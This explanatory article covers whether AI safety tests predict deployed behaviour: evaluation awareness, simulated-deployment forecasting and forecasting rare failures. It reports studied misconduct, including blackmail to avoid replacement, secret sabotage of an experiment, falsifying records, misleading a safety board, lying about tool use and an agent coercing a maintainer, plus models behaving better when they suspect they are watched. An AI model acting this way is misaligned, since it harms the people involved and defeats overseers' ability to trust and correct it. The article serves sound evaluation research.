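A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, for example from exam-style questions. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term refers to what a model can detect or write and does not imply that the model is conscious.

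In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test. The best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

Researchers can also look for signs in the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. They may look only for statements that the situation is an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend. Or they may look more broadly for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model.

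Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Setting | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming against users or developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
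| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

When asked, the model could identify nearly every conventional test, often from obvious clues such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". But in the tests for cheating, its reasoning mentioned an alignment test unprompted in only about one run in 80.

Evaluation awareness can also increase during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied successive versions of o3 from a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Across these versions, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests and stayed at zero in tests of ability.

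Conduct did not necessarily improve as models became more aware of oversight. In one test, a model could give a safety board a false copy of its answers to an earlier survey. Its reasoning increasingly referred to oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

Written reasoning can also mislead researchers, because a model may stop writing about tests but still respond to them. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, later training reduced misconduct from 95.2% of runs to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the training had made the model honest or had taught it not to write down its reasoning about graders.

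### Conduct when a model suspects a test

Recognising a test matters for forecasting only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined this in 2025 with a fictional scenario in which Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and the scenario made blackmail look like the only way to prevent the replacement. In one version, Anthropic instructed the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

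In 64.8% of 500 runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. In another 21.4%, it wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. In the remaining runs, it took no position on whether the situation was real. Without those runs, the correlation between writing that the situation was real and committing blackmail is about 0.54.

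The researchers did not assign the model either belief, so this correlation does not prove that the belief changed its conduct. The model might also have been more likely to treat the scenario as real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses an action. But if suspecting a test does make models behave better, conventional tests will underestimate how often they misbehave in deployment. The 55.1% figure is not a forecast of how often models would resort to blackmail in real offices, because the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make blackmail more likely.

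Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They searched for other kinds of failure in newer models. In one scenario, the model worked at a fictional AI laboratory and had objected to an experiment there. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

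This model showed no sign of behaving better when it suspected a test, though with 20 runs a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Developers therefore can't use the difference found for Claude Opus 4 to correct another model's test results. Lynch and colleagues also caution against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by trying it on only some of the models.

### Tests built from real conversations

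In December 2025, OpenAI described a way around the problem, which is to test new models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues explain how the method works:

1. The developers sample recent conversations between users and the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. A grading model checks the replies for known kinds of misconduct, and the developers look for new kinds.
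4. The share of replies that show each kind of misconduct becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the developers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones.

The method also avoids another weakness of conventional tests, in which developers often choose unusually difficult prompts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety document released with the model, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use. The model failed on 16.9% of the difficult prompts about violence, but the graders found disallowed content of this kind in only 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies, less than a thousandth of the test rate.

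Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results, although the model was already in use by then. These are some of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misconduct | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
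| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web search tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had looked something up. The observed rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds of misconduct.

Across three model releases, the forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mostly reflects common faults staying common and rare ones staying rare. For the 20 kinds of misconduct by GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given 0.87.

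The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change, by the scoring rule the researchers chose in advance. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But assuming no change is bound to do badly where the rate changed a lot, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change much.

The simulation was more useful for predicting whether misconduct would rise or fall. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content over the three releases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. This helps developers see which faults a new model has made worse. However, the same graders judged the simulated and real replies, so if they consistently miss some kind of misconduct, the forecast and the measured rate will agree but both will be too low.

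To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how the model's tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agents' tools are particularly hard to simulate, because the simulation has to supply the files, websites and error messages that the agent would have met. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools in programming tasks. At first, a judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original files and records of earlier tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A realistic simulation should help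 forecasts, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misconduct most connected with agents as for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which contain little that resembles an agent's work.

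### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it misbehaves in one of every 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has only about a 10% chance. In its comparison of the methods, OpenAI therefore recommends conventional tests for rare but severe risks, and simulated deployment for the range of problems that users are likely to meet.

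Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast misconduct that had not yet occurred in any test. A model's reply to the same prompt can vary, so a prompt that produces a safe answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers estimated this probability for each prompt and looked at how it grew among the most dangerous prompts as the sample became larger. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, they found that approximately

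−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimated from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of this minimum probability therefore falls by a third, from 3 to 2, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about 1.33 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.89 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 5% and 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce a harmful answer about once in eight attempts.

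Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast how likely Claude models were to reveal how to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose the harmful option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts for the worst of many sets of instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

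A forecast that is off by a factor of ten would be useless for many purposes, but a developer can still use it to judge whether to expect no failures or hundreds. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so their method does not forecast what happens when users start asking for something new.

### Failures that earlier tests had missed

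OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported failures of a kind that the company's existing tests had not captured. They occurred during limited internal use of a new model designed to work on a task for a long time. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

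OpenAI's explanation was that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Suppose the chance of an unwanted action is 1 in 10,000 at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one is 0.1% in a task with 10 steps, but 39% in a task with 5,000. A test that used only short tasks would make the model look almost perfectly safe, even though its conduct at each step would be the same in long ones.

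Tests can also reveal a type of failure before anyone has seen it outside an experiment. In its 2025 report on blackmail, Anthropic said it knew of no such conduct in real deployments. Lynch and colleagues have since described a case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained open-source software, to pressure him into accepting its contribution after he had rejected it. The earlier experiments had shown that agents might try to coerce people who stood in their way, but not how often this would happen or what would trigger it.

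### Does the human figure apply to models?

No published study seems to have measured how well conduct in tests correlates with conduct in deployment across a large and varied set of models. *Pressure Reveals Character* lists comparing its scores with incident reports and users' complaints as future work.

The most direct evidence comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who ranked five OpenAI models by how often they showed each of 18 kinds of misconduct, once in replies to WildChat conversations and once in real use. The average rank correlation between the two settings was 0.57, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used real conversations and the same safety systems as the deployed models, so it resembled deployment much more closely than most tests do.

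The rates that Williams and colleagues published allow a similar calculation for conventional tests. They cover four models and eight kinds of disallowed content for which scores on difficult prompts varied. Across the models, the rank correlation between those scores and the rates in real use ranges from −0.8 for violent wrongdoing to 0.8 for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing, and averages 0.35. Because there are only four models, the true average could be anywhere from about zero to 0.75.

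These two averages lie on either side of 0.4, but this is no reason to think that the same limit applies to models as to people. Even for people, 0.4 is not a fixed limit, because the correlation depends on the measurements, the individuals and the settings. Successive models from one company may differ much less than models from several companies, which would lower the correlation.

Models also differ from people in ways that could raise or lower the correlation. Researchers can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, which removes nearly all random error but leaves the effect of the setting, as averaging did at Carleton. They can also put copies of the same model into many settings and change one feature at a time, which a ward team cannot do with a patient.

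Developers train their models to do better on the tests. OpenAI notes that developers turn misconduct they catch in deployment into new tests, then work to improve the scores. If a model learns to behave well only when something looks like a grader, its scores will rise without its conduct improving elsewhere. Patients can also learn to behave well in front of staff, but they aren't retrained thousands of times until they pass a test.

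It is also less clear what counts as the individual for models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that deployed behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and tools, and who uses it for what. OpenAI's records support this view. The rate of a typical kind of misconduct varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from users, and some may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions.

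A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know how often it will misbehave, and even a perfect correlation across models can't provide that rate. The forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, which amounts to 1,700 cases in 100 million replies, but the observed rate would produce 35,200. The developers discovered the error only because they checked their forecast against real conversations, which outside researchers generally cannot see.
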